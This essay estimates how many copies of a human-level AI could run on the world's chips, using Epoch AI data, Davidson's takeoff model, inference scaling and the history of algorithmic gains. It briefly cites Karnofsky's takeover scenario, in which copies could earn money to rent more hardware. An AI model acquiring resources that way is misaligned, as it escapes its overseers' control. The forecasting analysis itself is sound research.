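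For the same reason, a count in H100-equivalents measures capacity for training better than capacity for running copies. Epoch AI says its conversions are most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit. Its newer index also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Using that index, Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. The shortage of memory therefore seems to be easing.

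### Who would hand over the chips?

The middle column of the table would require every owner to stop using its chips for anything else. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone held about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. If one of them built an AGI, it would have to persuade the companies it rents from, some of which are also its competitors, to move other customers off the machines.

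An AGI's developer could get more chips by renting them from other companies. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year for the whole of a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of another. How far the developer could outbid other users depends on how much computing power each copy needs, which is uncertain. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour. A copy that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s then costs $2 an hour, far less than a skilled professional, and its owner could pay several times the going rate and still make a profit. A copy that needs 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s costs $600 an hour, or $1.2 million for a working year of 2,000 hours. Some work is worth that much, but most isn't, and bidding for chips that are already scarce would raise the price further. Epoch AI estimates that rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Competing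 uses should therefore reduce the number of copies by a larger share in the lower rows of the table.

Governments could also intervene. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% has gone to or been made in China, according to Epoch AI. Neither country seems likely to hand over its chips to run the other's AGI.

Electricity is mostly an obstacle for chips still waiting to be installed, because the owners of running chips have already arranged their supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives an earlier count of 15 million H100-equivalents, which would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Cooling and other equipment roughly double that, to about 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A copy running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would therefore use 130 watts, close to what a human body uses, while a copy running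 at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would use 400 kilowatts.

Adapting software to different chips also takes time. A program written for Nvidia's chips doesn't automatically run well on Google's, which supply almost 4 million of the H100-equivalents in the count. Anthropic already uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so companies can adapt familiar kinds of model. An unfamiliar algorithm might need new low-level code for each type of chip, and nobody has measured how long that would take. Hardware layout matters too. A copy that fits on one chip can run anywhere, but one that needs 300 must have them close together with fast connections, which rules out gaming cards scattered across people's homes.

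Even without any diverted chips, one company could run many copies. If OpenAI stopped all its other work and its chips ran the new program at 30% of their peak speed, it could run about 520,000 copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, or 1,700 at 3 × 10¹⁷, provided that memory was not the limit.

### More copies, faster copies or one larger system

The figures so far assume that each copy works at human speed. An owner could instead run fewer, faster copies. If a copy that thinks ten times as fast needs ten times the compute, the chips that could run 16 million copies at human speed could run 1.6 million of the faster ones. Anthropic's description of "powerful AI" includes many copies running at pretty high speeds, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

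Running fewer copies can speed up each one only to a point, because a chip can't start the next step in a chain of thought until it has finished the last one. An H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so a program that fills that memory and reads all of it at each step can take at most 42 steps a second, even if the chip has arithmetic capacity to spare. Spreading the program over ten chips cuts the reading time to a tenth. But the chips then have to exchange results at every step, and as more chips are added, the exchange eventually takes longer than the reading. Running more copies avoids this problem, since they can work on separate tasks.

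The third choice is a larger system. Byrnes considers the counterargument that bigger AGIs will almost certainly be smarter, so if a gaming PC can support a human-level mind, a large cluster can support a radically superhuman one. On this view, the number of small systems matters less than who has the biggest. Byrnes disagrees because some dangers, such as the release of an engineered disease, depend on an AI's absolute capabilities, and the owners of larger AIs might fail to prevent them.

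A larger system also wouldn't be ready on the first day, because it would have to be trained. By the rule of thumb for language models, a system with ten times as many parameters takes a hundred times as much compute to train. The existing chips can run the finished program immediately, but using them to create a larger system means another training run, which could take months and might bring less improvement than hoped. In the meantime, an owner could let the existing program think for longer about each problem, or make many attempts and keep the best. That works well when good answers are easy to recognise, as with mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

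### Are a million copies a million experts?

Copies don't sleep, so one that ran all 168 hours of the week would work as many hours as about four people with 40-hour jobs. The 16 million copies in the middle of the table would supply the hours of some 67 million full-time workers, or roughly 2% of the world's labour force. The effect would be something like adding a medium-sized country to the world economy if each copy were as able as an average office worker, and far greater if each were as able as von Neumann. The estimates from the brain don't show which level of ability to expect, since von Neumann's brain presumably had about as many synapses as anyone else's.

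Copies of the same model can also share the same blind spots. If three human experts each get 10% of questions wrong and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on about one question in a thousand. Three copies with the same training may all be wrong on the same 10% of questions, in which case adding another million copies to check the answers won't help. Developers can give copies different instructions or train some of them further on special subjects. But training a model on one task often makes it worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and the specialised copies no longer share all their parameters, so they take up more memory.

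The copies would also have to coordinate. New copies all know the same things, unlike employees who have spent years in different jobs. What a copy learns on the job stays in its working memory unless it writes a report for the others or the developer trains that knowledge into the shared model. A million copies form about 500 billion pairs, so they can't all keep one another informed, and they would need managers, departments and summaries, much as people do. Developers can install an improvement in every copy at once, which no employer can do with a human workforce. Even so, on a single project where every part depends on the others, a few thousand fast copies might achieve more than a million slow ones.

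## What changes when progress has to wait for more compute?

In the easy-software case that Shulman and Sandberg described, the first human-level program needs most of a supercomputer to run, so only a few copies can run at first. Progress in language models has also had to wait for computing power, but mainly for training. A cluster large enough to train a model can run a great many copies of it afterwards. AGI could therefore arrive as soon as someone has enough computing power to train it and still create a hardware overhang.

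### Knowing the next step before anyone can pay for it

Progress in language models has been compute-gated because their performance improves with training compute in a regular way, which researchers call a scaling law. In its simplest form, a model's error at predicting text falls as a power of the compute C that went into training it:

error = a × C^(−b)

Researchers estimate the constants a and b from small training runs. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11%. (Fuller versions add a constant, because nobody can predict text perfectly.) Before they have the chips to train a model with a hundred times the compute of those runs, developers can use the curve to estimate how well it would predict text. The curve doesn't show which tasks that model could do or whether anyone would pay for it, but it gives developers a next step whose cost they know in advance.

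When progress has to wait for more compute, new abilities tend to appear in models that cost about as much to train as their developers can afford. If a given model had been affordable last year, someone would probably have trained it then.

According to Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models each took roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that such a run would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000. OpenAI needed those chips to serve customers and test new methods, and he thought it "would be pretty irresponsible" to use half of them for three months. GPT-5's main training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and he didn't expect a new run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.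 He considers a hundredfold increase every two years unrealistic, because capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, since it would require about fivefold growth a year.

OpenAI could have trained the larger model, then, if it had given up enough other work, but it also had a cheaper option. Developers had found that further training a finished model to reason through problems in writing brought comparable gains, for a time, at a tiny fraction of the cost. So even where scaling laws hold, a new idea can bring an improvement sooner than more chips can.

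### Davidson's model of a compute-gated takeoff

Tom Davidson's four-part report for Open Philanthropy (2023) is the fullest attempt to calculate how fast such a takeoff would be. He assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods, and that better methods only reduce this amount. This excludes the case Sandberg had in mind, in which more compute wouldn't help without a missing insight.

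Davidson combines methods and machines in a quantity he calls effective compute:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means the efficiency of training methods, so if methods become twice as efficient, each FLOP counts double. Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them.

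His best guess is that training the second kind of AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. The evidence is thin. Extrapolating from the link between brain size and IQ suggests a gap of about 100 times. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3, which was trained with about 300 times as much compute, suggests a gap closer to 100,000 times.

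In a simple version of the model, crossing the gap takes about eight years with human investment alone. At first, effective compute grows about fivefold a year, because developers can put a rising share of the world's AI chips into the largest run. Once that share reaches its limit, growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year. The room to raise the share is called a training overhang. Davidson estimated it at three to four orders of magnitude when he wrote, and expected it to shrink to one or two by 2030.

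In Davidson's model, takeoff tends to be faster if AGI is easy to train, because developers reach the gap while they can still enlarge their training runs quickly. Shulman and Sandberg argued instead that easy software makes for a gradual transition. The accounts differ because Shulman and Sandberg assume that a leading project already uses about as much computing power as anyone can assemble just before the breakthrough, while Davidson assumes that it could still use much more.

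Davidson then adds a feedback loop, in which AI takes over part of the research on software and chips and so speeds up both. AI also enlarges the economy, which pays for bigger training runs, and the resulting models automate more of the work. He estimates that if AI does a fraction x of the tasks, output rises by a factor of between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. The lower figure comes from people concentrating on the remaining tasks. The higher one also requires plentiful AI labour to make up for some of the scarcity of human labour. Automating half the tasks would multiply output by between two and eight.

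A more careful calculation without automation gives a takeoff of 12 years, and including the feedback loop from automation shortens this to 5. When Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with varied inputs, the median takeoff was about 3 years. Takeoff took less than 10 months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12 years in another tenth. He also expects superintelligence less than a year after AGI. Having to wait for compute therefore doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, since progress can be smooth and still very fast. Davidson put only about a 6% chance on a substantial jump that interrupts this smooth progress.

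Some of Davidson's inputs now look cautious. He assumed that the efficiency of training methods for AGI had been doubling every 2.5 years, but others estimate that efficiency has tripled each year for recent models, which means doubling in under eight months. He estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years and shorten takeoff. When he reran the model with a median training requirement of 10³¹ FLOP instead of about 10³⁶, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years. However, the model leaves out the time that companies need to gather data and put new systems to use, which would lengthen takeoff. Davidson allowed for this in his personal forecast, which kept the median at 3 years but gave a one in ten chance of more than 20.

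### What the training cluster can run afterwards

Davidson's scenario has an enormous hardware overhang. He assumes that, with the methods of 2020, AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run, and calculates that the world could run about 10 trillion copies by the time someone trains the first.

The same calculation works at the scale of recent models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The cluster has to deliver about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If one copy of the finished model needs 10¹³ FLOP/s, the same cluster can run about 1.3 million copies as soon as training ends. In general:

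copies = C / (T × r)

Here C is the training compute, T is the length of the run in seconds and r is the FLOP/s that one copy needs.

A rate of 10¹³ FLOP/s would suit a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 50 tokens a second. (A token is a word or part of one.) Running a model takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter and token, while training it takes about 6. With N parameters, D tokens of training data and a writing speed of s tokens a second, the formula becomes:

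copies = 6ND / (T × 2N × s) = 3D / (T × s)

The number of parameters cancels out, because a bigger model needs proportionally more compute both to train and to run. The overhang comes from the amount of data. One copy writes about 390 million tokens in 90 days, but by the rule of thumb, the model in the example trained on about 170 trillion in the same period. Training it therefore took far more hardware than running one copy does.

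If developers increase data in step with parameters, the number of copies of a model that its training hardware can run grows with the square root of training compute. Using a hundred times the compute over the same 90 days then allows ten times as many copies. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate of about 300,000 copies for GPT-4, each writing ten words a second, with a more extreme ratio predicted for GPT-5.

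The formula also exposes a problem with the 1.2 million copies of Llama 3 70B in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*. The post gives 15 trillion tokens of training data and a speed of 40 tokens a second, which for a 90-day run works out at about 145,000 copies. The post's figure is eight times higher because it counts a cluster of 24,000 GPUs, which is much more than a model of that size needs. Running at 40% of full speed, the cluster could have trained the model in about eight days. (Meta was also training a model with 400 billion parameters.)

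Holden Karnofsky reached a much larger number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He assumed that a human-level system would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run, so the same amount of compute used for training could run the system for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared this with 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and pointed out that the copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

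The table converts these estimates to a 90-day training run. Its third row changes one of Karnofsky's assumptions.

| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Running one copy (FLOP/s) | Copies on the training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10²⁶ | 10¹³ | 1.3 million |
| Cold Takes | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 1.3 billion |
| The same, with running cost by the rule of thumb | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 130 million |
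| Open Philanthropy | 10³⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 13 trillion |

Karnofsky's training run is 10,000 times as large as the one in the worked example, but each copy needs only ten times as much compute to run. Under the rule of thumb for language models, each copy would need a hundred times as much, leaving him a tenth as many copies. Davidson's ratio is even further from the rule. One possible justification is that a model might have to practice long jobs by working for weeks or months before getting feedback on whether it succeeded. Training would then take far more compute, but running the finished model would not. Nobody knows whether AGI needs this kind of training, and the answer could change the number of copies by several orders of magnitude.

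### What would the copies add?

Commenters on the "extreme compute overhang" post mostly accepted that many copies could run but doubted that they would amount to a superintelligence. One asked whether intelligence "stacks", so that a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 could together match a model several generations later, and thought that so far it didn't. Another pointed out that the world already has eight billion human minds. The post's author replied that those people are busy keeping civilisation going, while the copies could concentrate on improving AI. The commenter wasn't satisfied, and asked why far more people weren't already doing AI research if it were the most valuable thing for a million extra workers to do.

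Someone in the same thread raised catastrophic forgetting as a reason to doubt that a developer could merge what a million copies had learned. Someone answered that developers already train single models across many thousands of chips, which combine their updates as they go. The copies could send their hardest cases to a central group of a few thousand GPUs and download an improved model every few hours. This seems a good answer for copies that share one model, but not for copies that have specialised in different subjects.

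More recent evidence favours the doubters on stacking, and suggests that a million copies would be more like a large workforce than a single, much more capable mind. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam reviewed experiments with groups of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). He found that extra agents get through many problems faster but help much less with harder ones, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop, though he admits that the data are sparse. An introduction to his essay mentions a possible counterexample, OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which many people attribute to a large swarm of agents.

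The developer would also already have many copies of weaker models working for it. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference. If it had stopped all research and used those chips to serve models, its inference capacity would have grown about 2.5-fold, assuming that spending is roughly proportional to the number of chips. There might be millions of new copies, but they would mostly replace and add to older copies on the same machines.

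### Models that think for longer

The worked example assumes that a copy writing 50 tokens a second works about as fast as one person. That became harder to assume in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its score on a difficult mathematics test rose as OpenAI gave it more compute for each answer, an approach called inference scaling.

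In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord calculates how this affects the number of copies. If a model needs a hundred times as much inference for each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so the 1.3 million copies in the example become about 13,000. Alternatively, the cluster could still run 1.3 million copies, but each would take a hundred times as long to finish a task. Ord treats fewer copies and slower copies as roughly equivalent because the total work done in a day is the same.

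Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed. If their work needed a hundred times as much inference, they would run at between a tenth of human speed and human speed. The workforce would still be large, but it would have lost most of its advantage.

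Ord adds that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace, so governments and safety researchers could study them before they had much effect on the economy. Costs that high would require more than the hundredfold increase in the example. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that increase raises the cost of a copy from 2 cents an hour to $2, or to about $7 if the chips run at 30% of full speed. Another increase of about tenfold would make the copy as expensive as a well-paid professional.

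Inference scaling doesn't always reduce the number of copies, because developers can also use the extra inference during training. They have a model produce many attempts at a problem, select the good ones and train the next model on them. This compute adds to C in the formula instead of r, which makes the overhang larger. Ord reports that OpenAI may have trained its model o3 partly on the output of o1.

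Whether compute is better used for training or inference depends on how much each improves performance. Ord compared two curves that OpenAI published for o1 and concluded that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), points out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and that the curves rest on few data points. In another study, a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope of the curve, though that study used much less compute. The factor of 10,000 is therefore weak evidence about what developers can do now.

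### Has the work of one person become more expensive?

To find out how far inference scaling has reduced the number of copies, one would have to measure how much compute a model uses for each hour of human work it replaces, not just the length of its output. Bills can rise because models use more compute for the same task or because they complete larger tasks, a distinction Greenblatt draws in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). Only the first kind of increase lowers the number of copies. A model that does a week's work for $100, where its predecessor did an hour's work for $2.50, costs forty times as much per task but the same per hour of human work replaced.

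Researchers disagree about which has happened. Both sides start from METR's tests, which measure how long a task, in human working time, an AI can complete half the time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord finds moderate evidence that the hourly cost is rising exponentially. But Redwood Research finds no increase in cost relative to a person's when it compares successive frontier models, each at the task length it can complete half the time. Even when it caps spending at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models can complete doubles about every three months.

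Redwood's cap allows a rough check on the worked example. For a professional paid $64 an hour, 1/32 of the wage is $2, the assumed hourly rent of one H100. At that price, one H100 would do the work of one professional. The training cluster has the computing power of about 13,000 H100s at full speed, or 32,000 at 40% of full speed, so it would do the work of 13,000 to 32,000 people. That is close to the number left after the hundredfold increase. The agreement is partly luck, since the cap is an upper limit and prices include the seller's profit. Models also complete these tasks only half the time. But the check suggests that thousands or tens of thousands is more realistic than a million for a cluster of this size, at least when a model is new.

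Agents also need a lot of memory. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports figures for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. By August 2026, agents on OpenRouter were using 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from text the system had already processed and stored. Rereading stored text costs far less than processing it again, so costs rose less than token use, but the text still takes up memory while the agent works. The figures cover only one platform and come from one of its investors.

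Newer chips make up for some of this. Epoch AI's index of inference capacity assumes that each agent keeps 262,000 tokens in memory. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's GB300 can serve eight times as many such agents as its older H200, and the next generation should multiply that number by about 2.2. When Epoch AI checked the calculation with a real model, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted rate.

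An October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions if they used efficient open models. Those agents aren't AGIs, but if each copy of an AGI needed about as much chip capacity as one of these agents, its developer would be short of copies mainly because other companies owned the hardware.

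### How long would a costly model stay costly?

The first version of a model is usually the most expensive to run. Developers can train a smaller model to imitate it, shorten its reasoning or store its working memory more efficiently, and each new generation of chips lowers the price of a FLOP. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Each token was more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

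At that pace, developers would offset a hundredfold increase in the compute needed to run each copy in two to three years. The cluster in the example could run 13,000 copies on the first day, 65,000 to 130,000 after a year, and 1.3 million by the end of the second or third year. People would have some time to respond to the first copies before a million more arrived, though they might have less time if the copies helped with the engineering. Epoch AI warns that the pace may slow, because very small models may never make good agents, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of models trained to imitate larger ones.

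Some forecasters expect these savings to far outweigh the extra thinking. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its compute. But this assumes chips built specially for inference and large gains in algorithmic efficiency by then, so it doesn't show what today's clusters could do.

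### An overhang from training and an overhang from delay

When progress has to wait for more compute, the number of copies that can run on the first day depends on the ratio of the compute needed for training to the compute needed to run each copy. How long people have been thinking about AGI doesn't affect it. If better methods cut both compute requirements by a factor of ten, the developer can train the system sooner, on a smaller cluster, and that cluster can run the same number of copies. The developer can also estimate this number before training starts, because it knows the size of the cluster and roughly how much compute each copy will need.

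When progress is waiting on an idea, chips keep accumulating while researchers look for it. If available compute grows by 60% a year, a ten-year delay multiplies the number of copies that can run by 110, slightly more than enough to offset a hundredfold increase in the compute each copy needs. The 13,000 copies in the example would become about 1.4 million, and after another ten years, about 160 million. Nobody could prepare for a particular number, because until someone found the idea, nobody would know how much compute a copy needed or how much longer the wait would last.

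## How large have jumps from better algorithms been, and did finding them need large computers?

A late breakthrough would let many copies of an AGI run at once only if the new method used existing chips far more efficiently than earlier methods did. To come as a surprise, it would also have to be discoverable without the largest computers, because few organisations have those, and most of them would already be selling weaker versions of the system. Chess programs, image recognition and language models have long enough records to test both conditions.

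### Chess programs on old computers

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built specially for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a LessWrong user called hippke asked how much hardware a better program would have needed.

Hippke had Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, play 10,000 matches against slowed-down versions of itself and against older programs. A chess program looks ahead by examining possible positions, so Hippke imitated slower computers by reducing the number of positions Stockfish examined. Hippke then used old benchmarks to match each number to the year when real processors were that fast.

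Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average:

points per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess player with a lead of 100 Elo points can expect to score 0.64 points per game, and one with a lead of 500 can expect 0.95. The chess program Stockfish 8 plays at about 3,400 on recent hardware. On a home computer of 1997 it would have reached about 3,000, above Kasparov's rating of about 2,850. In Hippke's first test, it fell to his level only on a 100 MHz 486 processor, which came out in 1994. Hippke estimated the overhang at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

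A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke redid the calculation by measuring Stockfish on old processors. This moved the date for Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997, and hippke trusts the later date more. The PC programs in use at the time reached that level in about 2006, so the gap is still roughly ten years. The date is uncertain, though, because the post's measurements imply that a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 would have examined about 140,000 positions in the 22.5 seconds allowed per move, and Stockfish scored about 2,980 with that many.

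In the second test, Stockfish started at 17.5 million positions a move. It lost 500 points when its compute was cut 256-fold, and another 900 when it was cut a further 16-fold. hippke expects better chess programs to reduce the compute needed by less than 1,000-fold, because a very slow machine can't do much whatever software it runs.

Chess programs that use neural networks did worse on slow hardware. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old Pentium, and a larger network might not have run on it at all. An AGI that depends on recent kinds of chips would likewise be unable to run on the world's older ones.

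With a saving of two to three orders of magnitude, a computer that could run one copy of the old program can run 100 to 1,000 copies of the new one at the same strength. But Stockfish 8 dates from 2016, and its advantage over the programs of 1997 built up over nearly twenty years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps worth at least ten years of progress at the usual rate in the best program's yearly ratings from 1984 to 2018, and found none. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years, and part of it came from the rating list's move to faster computers. Chess players would have faced the whole overhang at once only if nobody had written a good program before 2016 and someone had then written Stockfish 8 in a single step.

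### Deep learning on gaming cards

Image recognition comes closer to a sudden breakthrough. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for about 15% of the test images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Its developers trained it on two gaming graphics cards that anyone could already buy before they found a method that used such hardware well.

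There was a large training overhang too. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the compute used in training runs has doubled about every six months since deep learning began. At that rate it grew a thousandfold in five years. A large company could have bought a thousand times as many cards in 2012 for about a million dollars. Enlarging the runs still took years, because people had to produce the extra labelled data that bigger networks needed and write software to spread the work over many chips.

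AlexNet was also much less efficient than later networks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown that the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's level fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. This supports the earlier suspicion that the first program built on a new idea will waste a lot of compute.

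AlexNet created a small hardware overhang, since people already owned millions of gaming cards that could run copies of it. No intelligence explosion followed, because image classifiers can't do research on better image classifiers. AlexNet is good evidence that a small group can find an important method on ordinary hardware, but not of what a million copies of a more capable program would do.

### Why the Transformer's advantage kept growing

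For language models, researchers usually measure an advance by its compute-equivalent gain:

gain = training compute with the old method / training compute with the new one

Both models must perform equally well. A gain of 2 means that the new method needs half as much compute.

The largest known gain came from the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. During training, it can process all the words of a passage at once, while the LSTM (long short-term memory) network it replaced reads them one after another. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at 20-fold to 50-fold, using figures from the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. Reasoning models are a more recent jump of similar size on some benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

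Gundlach's group found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. They trained models of both kinds with about 2 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the trend holds at larger scales, the ratio was about 77 for the training runs of 2017 and about 350 for those of 2023.

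This happens when the new method has a steeper scaling law. Take the formula from the previous section, error = a × C^(−b), and suppose that the two methods perform equally well with 10¹⁵ FLOP, with b at 0.05 for the old method and 0.06 for the new. If the new method uses C FLOP, then:

gain = (C / 10¹⁵)^(0.06/0.05 − 1) = (C / 10¹⁵)^0.2

The gain is 10 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 100 at 10²⁵ FLOP, although nobody has improved the method in between.

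Most other advances were small. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 by 2023, and the remaining changes Gundlach and colleagues counted cut it by a combined factor of 2.6. The total reduction since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, and the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the advances together might reduce the compute needed about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law brings in a decade.

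The larger totals depend on extrapolating a trend about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiments. Researchers have also put far more effort into making large Transformers work well than large LSTMs, so a fairer comparison might narrow the gap. The finding that the gain grows with scale is more credible than any particular figure for 2023.

These savings are in training compute, while a hardware overhang depends on the compute needed to run each copy. By the rule of thumb for language models, a method that cuts training compute 350-fold by shrinking the model and its data in equal proportion cuts the compute needed to run each copy about 19-fold (the square root of 350). A single such method would therefore increase the number of copies by less than a ten-year delay would, since compute that grows by 60% a year increases 110-fold in ten years.

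Because the gain grows with computing power, a later discovery also produces a larger jump. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that would cut the computation needed by a factor of 3 today, but by a factor of 100 if it were found later and used on bigger computers. This strengthens Shulman and Sandberg's argument, since waiting would increase both the number of chips and the advantage of the new method. But the growing advantage also makes a long wait less likely. Forethought points out that if nobody had thought of the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one might now beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one, and almost anyone who tried it would notice.

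### Could small experiments have found these methods?

Sanderson's group at the University of Chicago tested how much the value of an algorithmic advance depends on compute. Henry Josephson, a member of the group, described the work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter. The group calls an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps large models a lot but does little for small ones, or even harms them.

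The group trained cut-down versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. (Josephson's post gives a single size of 165 million.) Each run lasted 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of full training. The group added one method at a time and counted how many steps the modified model needed to match the final error of the unmodified one. If it never did, they compared the two models at the lowest error the modified model reached.

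| Method | What it changes | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps signals inside the network in a stable range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | How the model represents word order | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | How the chip moves data in and out of memory | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Shrinks the working memory each conversation needs | 0.67 | 0.93 |
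| Sparse attention | Compares each word with only some of the earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention saves no arithmetic, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. The last two methods made the small model worse and left the larger one about the same, which fits the group's idea of a compute-dependent advance. The gains reported for the larger model may be too low, because with either method it reached a lower error than the unmodified version (3.42 against 3.54 for sparse attention), which should give a gain above 1 by the paper's definition.

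The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it might be much smaller in a really large model. But two sizes so close together can't establish a trend. The group didn't test the two largest advances on its list, the Transformer and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of a large network for each word). It classified both as compute-dependent based on published results, with a gain of 7 to 11 for mixture of experts.

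Josephson concludes that the biggest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The group's paper is more cautious and says that researchers may often first spot a compute-dependent method in a small experiment. Its figures for the Transformer support the more cautious claim. The original models took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. At 40% of full speed, one H100 could do the first run in a little over two hours and the second in sixteen. Both runs took less compute than the best earlier translation systems, which had used between 7.7 × 10¹⁹ and 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, although the Transformer's inventors must also have run many other experiments.

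The Chinchilla rule supports Josephson's argument better. The rule it replaced was wrong partly because researchers had derived it from small models, and correcting it took a series of expensive runs. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Gundlach's group raises the possibility that some methods hurt small models but help large ones, and nobody with only a small computer would have reason to pursue those.

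Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress in algorithms hasn't slowed even though fewer projects now work at the largest scale. Josephson replies that "small" for a leading laboratory now means dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to identify promising methods. That may be right, but an outsider could still make a surprising discovery, though at a disadvantage against the big laboratories. At $2 an hour each, a hundred H100s cost about $34,000 a week, which a great many companies could afford.

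The Chinese company DeepSeek is an intermediate case, because it used less compute than its rivals but still a great deal. Under American restrictions on chip exports, it trained DeepSeek-V3 with 2.8 million chip-hours, the equivalent of 2,000 chips running for about two months. Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for a Llama model that performed about as well or worse. Several new methods contributed to DeepSeek's reduction in compute.

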